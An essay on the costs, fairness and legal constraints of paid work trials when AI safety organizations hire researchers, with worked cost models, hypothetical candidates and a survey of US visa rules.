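No safety organization has published how many hours its supervisors spend on a finalist. The closest figures come from MATS, where fellows also do short projects under experienced researchers. In the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, fellows reported that their mentors spent a median of two hours a week communicating with them, and a mean of three. MATS's *Summer 2026* page tells fellows to expect at least one hour a week with a mentor, and says two to three is not uncommon at ARC.

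A finalist takes more staff time than a fellow, because several people have to judge her. Suppose Ines's trial lasted four weeks. Her supervisor might spend eight hours preparing the project and then three hours a week with her, for a total of 20 hours. Four colleagues might each spend three and a half hours on the kick-off, the presentation, a written judgement and the final discussion, which adds 14 hours. Of these 34 hours, only the 12 her supervisor spends with her are the kind of supervision that MATS measured.

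An hour of staff time is harder to price. FAR.AI's *Senior Research Engineer* posting offers $150,000 to $250,000, and the midpoint is $96 an hour, so 34 hours would cost about $3,300. MATS, according to its retrospective, asked mentors how large a grant they would accept in place of its research managers, who handled some of the planning and check-ins, and how many productive hours they had gained from those managers. The answers from mentors who reported any gain implied that an hour of their time was worth $690 on average. At that rate, the staff time for one trial would cost $23,500, about twice the finalist's pay.

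That estimate is probably too high. The mentors valued research managers for more than the hours saved, so dividing the grant by those hours overstates what an hour is worth, and only about 15 mentors answered the question about the grant. Still, 95% of mentors said that time spent on another fellow would have been taken from their own projects. If an organization has plenty of money but few people who can lead research, a supervisor's hour is worth more than their salary suggests.

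Preparation can also take much longer than a day. After its 2018 trial, Open Philanthropy hired contractors to try out its work tests, and Muehlhauser thought that completing the training materials and model examples could take years. Open Philanthropy would have needed to do much of this work for new employees anyway.

### Confidential work

Some of the most realistic trial projects involve information an organization can't easily show to an outsider. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* describes sensitive evaluations that staff coordinate with AI companies and regulators, and METR has used companies' internal information about how they trained their models. A month after joining one of these projects, a finalist might be working for a competitor of the company involved. A non-disclosure agreement gives some protection, but a leak could still damage the organization's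 relationship with the company.

The alternative is to give finalists a project that uses only public models. This is safe, but the supervisor learns less about how they handle confidential results and work with outside partners, which is a large part of that job.

### Delay and lost finalists

The Effective Altruism Foundation took about two months to hire, including a one-week trial. The foundation was considering an eight-week application period and a four-week trial, which a commenter calculated would lengthen the process to 17 weeks. The longer trial would account for three of the nine extra weeks. Open Philanthropy took much longer, from February to December 2018.

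The finalist does useful work during a trial, so the trial delays the hiring decision more than the work. The greater danger is that she accepts another job before the organization decides. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) puts the pay of most researchers at leading AI companies at around a million dollars a year. BlueDot describes the safety organizations it interviewed as small and unable to compete with the salaries at big technology companies. Making the finalist wait a month to learn whether she has an offer puts a lower-paying organization at a further disadvantage.

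Open Philanthropy had feared losing many people to its demanding process, but fewer than 1% of applicants explicitly withdrew. That was reassuring about the process as a whole, but it is weak evidence about the trial, because most applicants never reached it, and some people may have dropped out without saying so or never applied.

### Hours for a whole hiring round

The Effective Altruism Foundation, unusually, published the total staff time its hiring round took. The round took about 400 hours, mainly from three people who spent about 30% of their working time on it. That total included researching and designing the process, and the foundation expected later rounds to take about 250 hours. The round led to two job offers, so it took 200 hours per offer, and a later round with the same result would take perhaps 125.

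These hours cover everything from the job advertisement to the reference calls, and the foundation did not say how many were spent on the trial week. It considered the time worthwhile, and suggested that teams with less time cut interviews rather than the trial.

Mieux Donner, a French organization that promotes effective giving, hired people on permanent contracts with a probation period, without a work trial. *From job posting to hire* reports that the organization spent about 160 hours on 424 applications and made three hires, or about 53 hours per hire. The jobs were different, and the total excludes any time managers spent assessing people during probation, so the comparison understates the time that hiring with probation takes.

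### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Half of an organization's finalists would be good fits and half would be poor fits. 85% of the good fits and 25% of the poor fits pass its four-week trial, and it hires everyone who passes. Each trial costs $13,500, which covers four weeks' pay at FAR.AI's midpoint and about four hours a week of a senior colleague's time, but not travel or computing.

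Of 100 finalists, 50 are good fits, and 42.5 of them pass the trial, as do 12.5 of the 50 poor fits. The organization therefore makes 55 hires, of whom 77% (42.5 / 55) are good fits. At $13,500 per trial, it spends about $24,500 on trials for each hire ($13,500 / 0.55).

The trial reduces the share of poor hires from 50% to 23%, so it avoids about 0.27 poor hires for every person hired. Since the trial costs $24,500 per hire, avoiding one poor hire costs $24,500 / 0.27, or about $90,000. If a poor hire does less damage than that, the organization would do better to skip the trial.

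Now suppose that every finalist would accept an outright job offer, but half of the good ones decline the trial, perhaps because they have jobs they can't leave. All the poor ones accept it.

| | Everyone accepts | Half of the good finalists decline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good finalists in the trial | 50 | 25 |
| Poor finalists in the trial | 50 | 50 |
| Good finalists who pass | 42.5 | 21.25 |
| Poor finalists who pass | 12.5 | 12.5 |
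| Total hires | 55 | 33.75 |
| Good fits among hires | 77% | 63% |
| Trial cost per hire | $24,500 | $30,000 |
| Poor hires avoided per hire | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Cost of avoiding one poor hire | $90,000 | About $230,000 |

The trial is as accurate as before, but the threshold is now about two and a half times as high. This happens only because good finalists decline more often than poor ones. If both groups declined equally often, 77% of hires would still be good fits, and the organization would only have to find more finalists. If about 71% of the good finalists declined and all the poor ones accepted, half of the hires would be poor fits, and the organization would have paid for the trials and gained nothing.

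### How the threshold moves

When everyone accepts, the threshold is

T = C / [p(1 − p)(a − b)],

where C is the cost of one trial, p is the share of finalists who are good fits, and a and b are the shares of good and poor finalists who pass. In the example this is $13,500 / (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6), or $90,000.

The threshold is proportional to the cost of a trial, so adding $8,000 of computing to each trial would raise the threshold from $90,000 to about $143,000.

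The accuracy assumed in the example is also high. Passing 85% of good finalists and 25% of poor ones corresponds to a validity of about 0.60, well above the 0.44 that Schmidt and Hunter reported for job tryouts lasting months. In the earlier example of 20 finalists, the trial passed 60% of the good and 20% of the poor, for a validity of 0.41. With those figures, the threshold is $135,000.

The term p(1 − p) is largest when half of the finalists are good, so a trial is worth most when the organization is most unsure. If its interviews screened well enough that 80% of finalists were good fits, the threshold would be about $141,000, and at 90% it would be $250,000. Most of Ines's interviewers already wanted to hire her, so if their confidence was well founded, her trial was probably poor value.

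Finding more finalists adds another cost. In the example, the organization needs one finalist per hire without a trial, but with a trial it needs 1.8 if everyone accepts and almost 3 if half of the good ones decline. If finding each extra finalist takes $5,000 of staff time, the thresholds rise to $105,000 and about $307,000.

In real trials, employers have tended to reject more people than in this example. The Effective Altruism Foundation made two offers after four trials, Open Philanthropy made four hires after twelve, and at Giving What We Can two of five finalists passed and one got the job. That is about three trials for each hire, but the number of vacancies limited offers, so some people who were turned down may have been good fits.

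The trial in the example rejects 15% of good finalists, and the only loss included for this is the cost of finding someone else. That is reasonable if there are many other good candidates, but it is a serious omission if the rejected finalist was one of three people in the world who could have led the project.

### What the organization gets back

Some of the $13,500 pays for work the organization wants. If the results of an average trial were worth $4,000, the net cost would be $9,500 and the first threshold would fall to about $63,000.

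They may often be worth less than that. Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, expected research analysts' first few months to "lean pretty hard toward the training end", with their assignments gradually becoming more useful in themselves. Open Philanthropy also got less useful work from its 2018 trial because the participants shared a project, and a dozen estimates of one programme's impact are not worth twelve times as much as the first. Ines's question was new and her team wanted the answer, so her results could save a colleague some work. But if she leaves, someone has to read her code, check it and finish what she started.

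A more dependable saving comes from the finalists who are hired, because during the trial they learn the code and the team's habits, which would otherwise have taken their first four weeks on the payroll. If those weeks would have cost the same either way, the only extra expense is the trials of people who don't join. The cost per hire then falls by $13,500, from $24,500 to about $11,000, and the threshold falls from $90,000 to about $40,000. If half of the good finalists decline, the threshold falls from $230,000 to about $127,000.

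The saving shrinks if the job starts months after the trial, or if the trial project is unrelated to the job. To get the full benefit, an organization should give finalists a project they could continue if hired.

### Hiring at once and dismissing later

Instead of running a trial, the organization could offer the finalist a job immediately and dismiss her during probation if she proves to be a poor hire. If she earned $155,000 a year and left after three months, she would cost the organization $38,750 in pay and about $3,700 for three hours a week of a senior colleague's time, or roughly $42,500 in total. Even if the organization then spent 250 hours on a new hiring round, at $96 an hour, the total would be only $66,500.

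That is between $40,000 and $90,000, so for an employer who dismisses promptly, whether a trial is worthwhile depends on how much of it doubles as training. If the same person stayed for a year, she would cost about $170,000, which justifies a trial even by the $90,000 threshold, provided good finalists accept it. If half of them decline, $170,000 justifies the trial only if the four weeks replace at least about 60% of the new hire's first month.

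These sums assume that a poor hire produces nothing of value. Most poor hires still do some useful work, so they cost less than this. But a researcher who publishes a false result or takes up half of a supervisor's week could cost far more than her salary.

So the case for a trial depends heavily on how readily managers dismiss people. Schmidt and Hunter remark that supervisors hate dismissing people and lower their standards to avoid it, so many poor hires probably stay longer than they should. Suppose managers dismiss some poor hires at three months and keep the rest for a year. The average poor hire then costs more than $90,000 if managers dismiss fewer than 63% of them at three months. No safety organization has published how many people it dismisses during probation, but any that has hired for several years could work out the share of its poor hires it dismissed by then and compare it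 with 63%.

Compared with probation, a trial also shifts risk from the organization to the finalist. An organization that hires on probation commits itself first and pays for several months if it was wrong, whereas it can end a trial after four weeks without having promised anything. How much risk the finalist takes on depends on her situation. A trial is safer for her if she can take leave from her present job, because she can go back to it. If she has to resign first, she is usually better off with an offer, even one that the employer can easily withdraw. Open Philanthropy took on some of this risk by paying its triallists severance.

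A dismissal can be especially hard on a small team. In a team of five, it removes a fifth of the staff, and the people who remain have to take over the dismissed person's work and may wonder whether they are next. A triallist who doesn't get an offer leaves a smaller gap, because nobody had planned next year's research around her. The Effective Altruism Foundation wrote from its own experience that small teams have little slack for friction, and warned that settling for a less than great hire takes up management time. It also passed on the objection that effective altruism organizations may have more money than a typical start-up, and that recruits who share their culture may need less of senior staff's time.

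A team of a hundred can absorb a dismissal much more easily than a small one, and is more likely to have managers who have dismissed someone before. That may be one reason the largest safety employers list no trial, although none of them has said so.

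## Candidates with jobs or families

Some finalists can accept a trial far more easily than others who are just as good. In a hypothetical example, three finalists for a job at a safety organization in Berkeley all have permission to work in the United States and would do the job equally well.

- Owen is 24, finished a master's degree in June and has no job. His parents' health insurance covers him.
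- Divya is an engineer at a large AI company. She earns $200,000 a year, has fifteen days of annual leave and gets health insurance through her employer.
- Ruth lives in Chicago with her partner and their children, aged four and seven. She earns about $1,500 a week as a freelance programmer and has insurance through her partner's job. Her partner works full time, and she can't spend a month in another city.

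Suppose the trial pays at the annual rate of $155,000 used earlier, and the organization covers travel and lodging. While Ruth is away, her family needs an extra $500 of childcare a week. All amounts are before tax.

| | Owen | Divya | Ruth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Two weeks** | | | |
| Leave | None needed | 10 of her 15 days | None, but two weeks without clients |
| Income | Gains $6,000 | Gains $6,000 on top of her salary | Gains $3,000 |
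| Insurance | No change | No change | No change |
| Childcare | None | None | $1,000 |
| Risk | Two weeks not spent job hunting | Five days of leave left for the year | Small |
| **Three months** | | | |
| Leave | None needed | 65 working days, so she must resign or get unpaid leave | None, but clients may go elsewhere |
| Income | Gains $38,750 | Loses $11,250 | Gains $19,250 |
| Insurance | No change | Loses it if she resigns | No change |
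| Childcare | None | None | $6,500, and three months away from her children |
| Risk | Misses other openings | Ends up unemployed | Has to rebuild her business |

All three could manage a two-week trial. Divya would even be paid by both her employer and the organization running the trial, but the trial would use up two-thirds of her annual leave, so she could do only one a year. If two organizations interested her, she would have to choose between them before either had made an offer.

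Only Owen is likely to accept a three-month trial. If Divya resigned, got no offer and then took four months to find work, she would lose about $66,700 in pay. Ruth would come out $12,750 ahead after paying for childcare, but she still can't go. Higher pay would partly solve Divya's problem but would do little to make the trial possible for Ruth.

Owen's position is comfortable only if he can afford to wait for the trial. At Open Philanthropy, the trial started seven months after the job was announced. A graduate without savings would probably have taken another job by then and been in much the same position as Divya.

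A parent who lives near the office can attend a trial more easily but may still look worse than a candidate who can work longer hours. If Owen works the 60-hour weeks that are common at Lightcone, he puts in 120 hours over two weeks, while a parent who leaves at five to collect the children puts in about 80. That difference is relevant if the job takes 60 hours a week, but if it takes 40, the supervisor may mistake the extra work Owen does in his free evenings for greater ability.

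### What a current employer can forbid

Divya's contract still binds her while she is on leave. Google's code of conduct requires employees to avoid jobs with competitors or business partners if the job could influence their judgement, or appear to, in a way that could harm the company. The rule leaves room for some outside work. A non-profit that studies public models might be neither a competitor nor a partner, but an organization that tests the company's unreleased models could well count as a partner. Employees who may have a conflict of interest are supposed to discuss it with their manager and the ethics team. Under rules like these, Divya might have to tell her manager that she is trying out for another job, and she could be dismissed for breaking the rules.

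Ownership of her results is a harder problem. Section 2870(a) of California's Labor Code, quoted in the Federal Circuit's *Whitewater West Industries v. Alleshouse* (2020), bars employers from claiming an invention that an employee developed entirely on their own time and without the employer's equipment, supplies, facilities or trade secrets. The protection doesn't apply if the invention relates to the employer's business or planned research, or results from work the employee did for the employer.

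Suppose Divya spends her leave on Ines's question, whether a small AI model can catch sabotage in code that a larger one writes. She uses a laptop that the safety organization lends her. Her employer builds AI models that write code, so it could easily argue that her work relates to its business. *Brilliant Idea. Now Who Owns the Patent?*, a note by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, says that courts tend to read "related to" broadly. Section 2872 of the California Labor Code would also require Divya to prove that her invention was exempt.

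Employers can claim ordinary code as well as inventions. Business Insider's *Google can claim rights over code that its employees write* reports that staff had to go through an approval process to keep the rights to code they wrote for outside projects. Former employees said the process was so long that it kept them from contributing to open-source software, and that the company's claim could put those projects at risk. If a safety organization publishes Divya's code or builds on it, another company may likewise own part of the organization's work. The organization could instead give her an exercise whose result it will never use, but then the trial would no longer involve real work.

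She would be safer if she resigned first. Richard Alleshouse, the engineer in the *Whitewater* case, designed surfing rides for water parks. He left his employer on August 3, 2012, started a notebook of product ideas the next day and applied for patents with a business partner that October. His old contract covered even inventions he made after leaving, if they were connected to the company's business. Both sides agreed that he had the ideas after he left and used no confidential information, and the Federal Circuit held that the clause was void under California law. Nobody had cited a California appeal decision directly on the point, so the court was predicting how the state's highest court would rule. Employers in California can still claim current employees' inventions if they relate to the employer's business, the law firm Hunton notes.

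So the law protects Divya's trial work best if she has already quit her job, and she took leave to avoid that risk. Her other option is to get her employer's written permission, but many people would rather not ask for it before they have an offer.

### Objections from people who hire and apply

The commenter who calculated that the Effective Altruism Foundation's plans would extend hiring to 17 weeks also argued that very few companies would give someone four weeks off to try out for a job elsewhere. Most finalists would therefore have to resign for about a 50% chance of being hired, since the foundation had made two offers after four trials. That left people who were out of work but didn't urgently need income, and perhaps some retired people who wanted to return to work. The commenter liked trials in general, provided they were fairly paid.

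The odds were slightly better than that, since a third finalist got an extended trial, and the foundation was only considering a four-week trial. But the objection fits Divya's case well, because four weeks is 20 working days and she has only 15.

Another forum member, who had talked with perhaps a hundred software developers looking for jobs in effective altruism, warned employers that a trial would be "a deal breaker for many". When asked what percentage that meant, the adviser had no figure and was more concerned about which people a trial would intimidate. In the adviser's view, many of the best candidates already have jobs and are considering several organizations, so they can't do a trial at each. The adviser had just hired a developer who worked full time and, they assumed, could not have done a trial without quitting.

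Candidates also told the adviser that they had decided not to apply because a requirement sounded strict, only for the employer to say later that it didn't really care about that requirement. Some safety organizations say they can be flexible about trials, but even one that would happily change the format for Divya loses her if she stops reading at the word "required". The adviser recommended describing any flexibility in the job post itself.

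These are one person's recollections, and developers who seek advice may have more trouble finding work than others. But the recollections include people who never applied and so don't appear in an employer's records. The adviser, who had personally asked for a trial, also pointed out that some candidates want one. In a reply to Rockwell, the adviser defended an employer's right to accept a smaller pool of candidates in exchange for better information, since anyone who dislikes the terms can choose not to apply.

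Rockwell objected that long trials shrink the pool of candidates and make people accept insecurity to get a "dream job". Another participant in that discussion, ben.smith, thought it acceptable for candidates to take a few days' leave if the trial lasted no more than about 40 hours and paid within roughly 20% of the job's rate. A 40-hour trial would use five of Divya's fifteen days of leave. These limits would rule out most of the trials that safety organizations advertise.

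### Under 1% withdrew

Open Philanthropy's experience seems to contradict these objections. Muehlhauser reports that fewer than 1% of applicants explicitly withdrew, even though the hiring process ended with a three-month trial.

The withdrawal rate excludes people who never applied. Suppose 1,000 suitable people read an advertisement that mentions a three-month trial, and 400 of them decide not to apply because of it. The other 600 apply, and five later withdraw. The withdrawal rate is 0.8%, although the trial deterred 40% of the suitable people. The rate would be about the same if the trial had deterred nobody.

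It also gives little information about the people who were invited. Of 17 invitees, 12 took part in the trial. One of the other five may have been the applicant whom Open Philanthropy hired without a trial, and the rest may have had unrelated reasons for not taking part. If all five had withdrawn because of the trial, they would be 29% of those invited but under 1% of any pool larger than 500.

Good candidates sometimes hesitate to apply. Muehlhauser thought that 7 of the 17 invitees, and 3 of the 5 people eventually hired, each had at least a 25% chance of not applying if Open Philanthropy hadn't encouraged them. The Effective Altruism Foundation had to persuade two of its four finalists to apply. Nobody has reported why these people hesitated, and many may have doubted that they were good enough. Still, some equally strong people whom nobody contacted probably didn't apply.

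Open Philanthropy made its trial more affordable with a salary, health insurance, help with housing and moving, and three months' severance. The severance would matter most to Divya. If she has an even chance of an offer and would lose $66,700 after a rejection without severance, her expected loss is about $33,300. Severance of $38,750 reduces it to about $14,000. If her chance were four in twelve, the rate at which Open Philanthropy hired from the trial, her expected loss would be $44,400 without severance and $18,600 with it.

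Under the same package, Owen can choose almost freely, since he risks little and gets up to six months' pay. Ruth benefits less because her partner has a job in Chicago and her older child is in school there, so her household can't easily use help with housing and moving. A generous package therefore makes a long trial much fairer to people with jobs but helps people with families little.

### How application costs change who applies

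No published study appears to test whether a trial of a week or more changes who applies. But labour economists have studied smaller demands, and some of their results support the objections.

In *Motherhood and Constraints during Job Search*, Philippe and Skandalis (2026) followed about 350,000 people in France who had lost their jobs involuntarily. They recorded how many applications each person sent through the public employment service's website, and when. Mothers sent 12.2% fewer applications than similar women without children and were 11.7% less likely to find a job within six months. Fathers did not differ from other men on either measure.

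The timing suggests that childcare is part of the reason. Mothers' application rate fell by 20.5% during hours without school. Fathers also shifted their applications around school hours, but only about half as much. When France introduced school on Wednesday mornings in 2013 and 2014, mothers began to send more applications, mainly on Wednesdays, but fathers did not.

Philippe and Skandalis found the same shift in timing among women who had worked full time, earned relatively high wages or worked in mostly male occupations, so it isn't limited to people who had already chosen less demanding work. They also found that applications mothers sent outside school periods were 14% more likely to lead to a job than their other applications. They suggest that mothers with little time apply only for the most promising vacancies and pass over other good ones. If half an hour of childcare can affect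 whether someone fills in a form, two weeks in another city should affect many more people. The study doesn't measure how many more, and because everyone in it was unemployed, it doesn't cover people in Divya's position.

Cost can also keep out the people an employer most wants. J-PAL's *Attracting Talented Workers by Reducing Application Costs in Ethiopia* summarizes an experiment with an employer hiring clerks in Addis Ababa. Researchers randomly divided 4,689 callers who asked about the job. Some heard that they would get about $4.50 for completing the application tests, while a comparison group heard only the usual terms. In the comparison group, 41% applied. The payment raised the application rate by 11.5 percentage points and also raised applicants' average scores on a test of cognitive ability.

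The work of applying seems to have discouraged good candidates in this experiment, although employers often make applying laborious to discourage people who would be a poor fit. *The Selection of Talent*, the academic paper on the experiment, estimates that applying was expensive and cost abler jobseekers more. The improvement came mainly from women, unemployed people and people with less experience. Money was very tight for many of them. J-PAL cites an estimate that active jobseekers in the city spent a quarter of their weekly budget looking for work. The researchers asked local managers to predict the effect, and 66% underestimated how well applicants offered the payment would score.

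This is good evidence that employers can misjudge who their process puts off. Its implications for trials are less clear. The payment drew in people more like Owen than Divya, and a paid trial already compensates him. A paid trial may work as the payment in Addis Ababa did, by letting someone without money spend time on an application.

Other studies give reason to doubt that making a hiring process easier always helps. *How to Attract Talent?* (Fuchs, Heinz and colleagues, 2025) randomly varied the job advertisements of a leading technology firm. Stressing flexibility brought in more entry-level applications from both women and men, but there was limited evidence that these applicants were stronger or a better fit for the firm. Stressing career advancement attracted more strong applicants and raised entry-level applications from men. A safety organization that dropped its trial might likewise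 get more applicants of much the same quality.

Time and effort also don't explain all of the difference between how often women and men apply. *The Broken Rung* (2024) examines applications for promotion through an internal job portal. Applying took less than five minutes, but women applied much less often than men. One explanation the study considers is that women expect a lower chance of success, perhaps because they fear discrimination. If something similar happens with trials, shortening one from three months to two weeks would help Ruth but would not persuade everyone who had stayed away to apply.

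### People without prestigious credentials

Supporters of trials also argue from fairness. Adrià Garriga Alonso, replying to Rockwell, called paid trials "awesome" for hiring, especially for finding good candidates who lack the usual credentials, such as a degree from an elite British or American university. He added that many jobseekers don't have a job. Suppose Owen's master's degree is from a university that none of the staff has heard of. Interviewers may hesitate over his CV, but a two-week trial lets them see his work directly.

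A commenter called Elizabeth made a related argument for trials, even though a good friend of hers had a very bad experience with one and she thought less of the organization for it. She expected that without trials, jobs would become "even more of a club", because employers would rely on references from people they knew. She also thought employers would put more weight on unpaid work. Having to do unpaid work would be no easier for Ruth than a trial. The independent project that impressed Hobbhahn took three months, and someone with two small children would have to do it in the evenings without pay.

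The argument is plausible, but a trial can only help people who hear about the job and are invited to the trial. Open Philanthropy held its long trial last, after screening CVs and giving work tests. Of the 58 applicants who did best on the work tests, 90% had heard about the job through several sources in its existing networks. Muehlhauser was also disappointed by how little diversity the pool had, despite special outreach and blind grading of work tests.

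A shorter test might also provide much of the same benefit. Anthropic's four-hour take-home test did so before AI models could beat it, and Divya could have taken it on a Saturday. The case for a trial on these grounds is therefore strongest when staff are still unsure about someone like Owen after a good work test and would reject him without more evidence.

### Data that would settle it

A safety organization could measure how many people its trial deters by copying the design of the Addis Ababa study, where the researchers began with a list of people who had phoned and so knew who had not applied. It could ask people to register their interest, then send half of them a job description with a required two-week trial and the other half a description that offers an alternative. It would then compare how many people in each group apply, how many of the applicants have jobs or children, and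 how well the applicants do on the first work test. The questions about jobs and children should be voluntary, and nobody who assesses candidates should see the answers.

A study would need nearly 400 applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share of applicants who have jobs. The Effective Altruism Foundation had 66 applicants in total, so several organizations would probably have to pool their results.

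Measuring the benefit to people without credentials is easier to start. Before each trial, staff would write down whom they would hire on the evidence so far. Afterwards they would count how often the trial changed the decision for or against someone without a well-known degree or contacts in the field. A year later they would check how those hired were doing. If ten trials led to one good hire whom staff would otherwise have rejected, but the comparison of job descriptions implied that two equally good people with jobs had stayed away, the trials would be losing more good candidates than they found.

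Until somebody collects those figures, an organization can at least ask every finalist who turns down a trial why, and whether they would have accepted a job offer instead.

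## Visas and employment law

A safety organization may be able to sponsor a foreign researcher for a permanent job but have no practical way to pay the same person for a two-week trial. Most work visas cover one job with one employer, who has to describe the job, promise a wage and file papers before the work starts. This is reasonable for someone who will stay three years, but the paperwork for a trial can take longer than the trial itself. A business visitor can enter with much less paperwork but is not allowed to work for the organization.

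This section describes general rules, which change often, and is not legal advice.

About 40% of the people who applied to Open Philanthropy in 2018 said they would need a visa to work in the United States, as did 30% (about 17) of the 58 who did best on its work tests. In a group of 58, the drop from 40% to 30% could easily be due to chance. Muehlhauser wrote that work visas were fairly difficult to get that year, although Open Philanthropy had since made substantial progress. He did not report how many of the people invited to the trial needed a visa. Some applicants who said they would need one may have been students who could already work for a year or more, so the share who could not have done a paid trial was probably smaller.

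| Finalist's situation | Paid trial in a US office? | What to file | Time before the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On another employer's H-1B | Yes, once the organization files its own petition | Labor condition application, then Form I-129 | Roughly 2–4 weeks |
| F-1 graduate in the first year of practical training | Yes, if the work relates to the degree | A report to the school | Almost none |
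| F-1 graduate on the science and technology extension | Yes, if the employer qualifies | A training plan, Form I-983 | Days to weeks |
| F-1 student before graduation | Sometimes | Approval from the school, and for some training from the government too | Days to about 3 months |
| Business visitor | No | Nothing makes ordinary trial work lawful | – |
| Working from their own country | No US work permission needed | A contract and tax form, plus whatever local law requires | Usually days |

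### On another employer's H-1B

Owen, Divya and Ruth, the finalists in the earlier example, could all work in the United States without seeking permission. Suppose instead that Divya's employer sponsors her on an H-1B, a temporary visa for jobs that require at least a bachelor's degree in a relevant subject. UC Merced, a Californian university, tells its scholars that the visa is "employer specific", and each new employer has to prepare an entirely new application.

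Divya doesn't have to leave her job to do the trial. RN Law Group's *Exploring Concurrent H-1B Employment* explains that a second employer can file a petition for "new concurrent employment" while the first job continues. The safety organization would start with a labor condition application, promising the Department of Labor that it will pay at least the going local wage. The department normally takes up to seven working days to certify the application. The organization would then file Form I-129 with US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides the petition.

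Divya can start work once the organization has filed its petition, without waiting for USCIS to decide. The Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #62W* (2016) calls this portability and adds that a new employer may already hold a certified application for the same kind of work, which would save a week. If Divya would rather wait for an answer before starting, USCIS will act on the petition within 15 business days for an additional fee.

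The law permits a paid trial in her case, but the organization has to prepare almost the same petition for ten days' work as for a job lasting three years. It has to show that the ten days are a real job at a professional level, and it has to pay government fees and probably hire a lawyer. If it wants to keep her beyond the dates in the petition, it has to file again.

The organization could file a single petition, for the permanent job, and end her employment after two weeks if the candidate did badly. But the petition must be for a genuine job, so the organization would be offering her that job and treating the first two weeks as probation.

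Skipping the petition would be a bad mistake. Legal Services Incorporated's *I am currently in the U.S. on H-1B status* lists several conditions for starting a new job when the petition is filed, including that the worker has not been employed without authorization. If the organization paid Divya informally for a trial and later wanted to hire her, she might no longer be allowed to start quickly, and she would have put her stay in the country at risk.

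Resigning for the trial is also riskier on an H-1B. A worker whose job ends generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, and the government can allow less, according to Berardi Immigration Law's *H-1B Portability for Employers*. In the earlier example, Divya took four months to find work after a failed trial. On an H-1B, she would have had to leave the country or find another basis for staying about halfway through that search. The government has proposed a stricter rule under which some workers would become deportable as soon as they stopped working for the employer linked to their visa, de Guzman (2026) reported in September in *Trump Administration Proposes Cutting Grace Period for H-1B and Other Visas*.

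Some researchers instead hold an O-1, a visa for people with extraordinary ability. It also ties them to a named employer or agent, and they can't start a trial with a new one until USCIS has approved, not just received, a second petition.

### Students and recent graduates

Foreign students on F-1 visas can apply for Optional Practical Training (OPT), which allows paid work in their field of study. Under the current rules, as summarized in *DHS Proposes $70,000 Fee for Foreign Student Work Program* (2026), the school recommends the student, USCIS authorizes the employment, and OPT lasts up to 12 months at each level of education. A degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics can add 24 months.

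Owen's work permit can take around three months to be approved, so he needs to apply before he graduates. Once he has it, he is the easiest foreign finalist to try out. During the first 12 months he can work for almost any employer, even for just two weeks, provided the work relates directly to his degree. He only has to report the job to his school. A trial of at least 20 hours a week also counts as employment, which helps him because he may spend only 90 days of those months unemployed.

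The 24-month extension is stricter. The employer must belong to E-Verify, a government system for checking permission to work, and must complete a training plan that sets out what Owen will learn, who will supervise him and how. He must send the plan to his school within ten days of starting. A large organization may already do all this, but a team of five that has never enrolled in E-Verify may not think a two-week trial justifies enrolling.

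Students who haven't finished their degree can sometimes use curricular practical training, which the school itself approves. This is much quicker than OPT, but the work has to be an integral part of the curriculum. A summer research placement may qualify, but a trial that starts mid-term because a safety organization has a vacancy probably won't.

Work authorization through Optional Practical Training (OPT), the easy case for a paid trial, may soon become rare. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) proposed charging $70,000 for a student's initial OPT and $30,000 for any later period. DHS's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026) gives preventing fraud and protecting American workers as reasons. The fees would total $100,000 for a graduate who used both the first 12 months and the extension. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Shen (2026) objected in *Comment on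 NPRM to Impose Fee on Optional Practical Training* that an internship before graduation could add another charge. The school would have to pay before it could recommend the student.

The fee was still a proposal when Shen commented in November. A safety organization wouldn't have to pay it for each trial, but the fee would probably lead schools to recommend far fewer students, so far fewer finalists would arrive with permission to work.

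### Visitors and people abroad

A finalist visiting the United States on a business visitor's visa can't do paid trial work there. Business visitors may attend meetings and conferences, negotiate contracts and go to job interviews. They may accept reimbursement of their travel costs, but not an American salary for work they do during the visit. People who enter under the visa waiver programme, which lets citizens of some countries visit without a visa, face the same limits.

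Making the trial unpaid doesn't solve the problem, because a visitor who does a staff researcher's work is still working. Wage law also generally requires employers to pay for useful work. Charities can accept genuine volunteers, but someone who spends two weeks on a charity's research in the hope of a job is hard to describe as one. Since immigration law rules out paying the visitor and wage law may require it, the organization is left with activities that aren't work, such as a long interview in which the finalist presents past research, meets the team and answers hard questions.

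METR pays for its two-day trials "subject to visa and other restrictions". It does not publish how often it has to withhold pay, or what it has candidates do during the two days if it can't pay them.

An exception allows nonprofit research organizations to pay business visitors an honorarium for a "usual academic activity" lasting up to nine days. A visitor may accept such payments from no more than five institutions in six months. A lecture would qualify, but two weeks of coding on the organization's project would be too long and probably wouldn't count as a usual academic activity. An organization would want a lawyer's opinion before relying on the exception even for a two-day trial.

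If the finalist stays at home and works remotely, American immigration law doesn't restrict the work. The law depends on where she physically is, so if she flies to Berkeley and does the same work from a hotel room, she is working in the United States. At home she needs permission to work under local law, which a citizen has. She and the organization also have to settle whether she is an employee there and who pays which taxes. Some organizations pay a local company to employ the person on their behalf. Arranging this is usually much faster than getting a visa, although remote work changes what the supervisor can observe.

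### The H-1B cap and the new fees

The H-1B visa is usually impractical for a two-week trial. A company hiring someone who has never held an H-1B usually needs a place under an annual cap of 65,000 visas, plus 20,000 for people with advanced American degrees. Employers enter a lottery for these places in March, and successful candidates can start in October at the earliest. Since February 2026, the odds have depended on pay, with a job at the highest of four wage levels getting four entries and one at the lowest getting one, according to MU Visa Advisor.

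Some employers are exempt from the H-1B cap and can file at any time of year. ImLaw's *H-1B Cap-Exempt Employers and Individuals* lists nonprofit universities, nonprofits affiliated with them, nonprofit research organizations and government research organizations. Palisade told candidates in late 2024 that it was exempt and could sponsor visas for technical roles. None of the jobs it was advertising was in research, and a reader asked whether it would sponsor visas for any of them.

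Since January 2025, the exemption has required research to be a "fundamental activity" of the nonprofit, though not necessarily its main one. Lightcone, which does no research, would probably need some other basis. The test may change again. Espinoza Jaen (2026) reported that DHS had sent the White House a rule on who qualifies, and that its text was not yet public.

Even with the exemption from the lottery, a researcher abroad would still need an approved petition and usually a visa appointment at a consulate, which can easily take months. The process is worthwhile for a permanent job, so Palisade could truthfully offer to sponsor a researcher even if it had no practical way to bring them to Berkeley for a trial.

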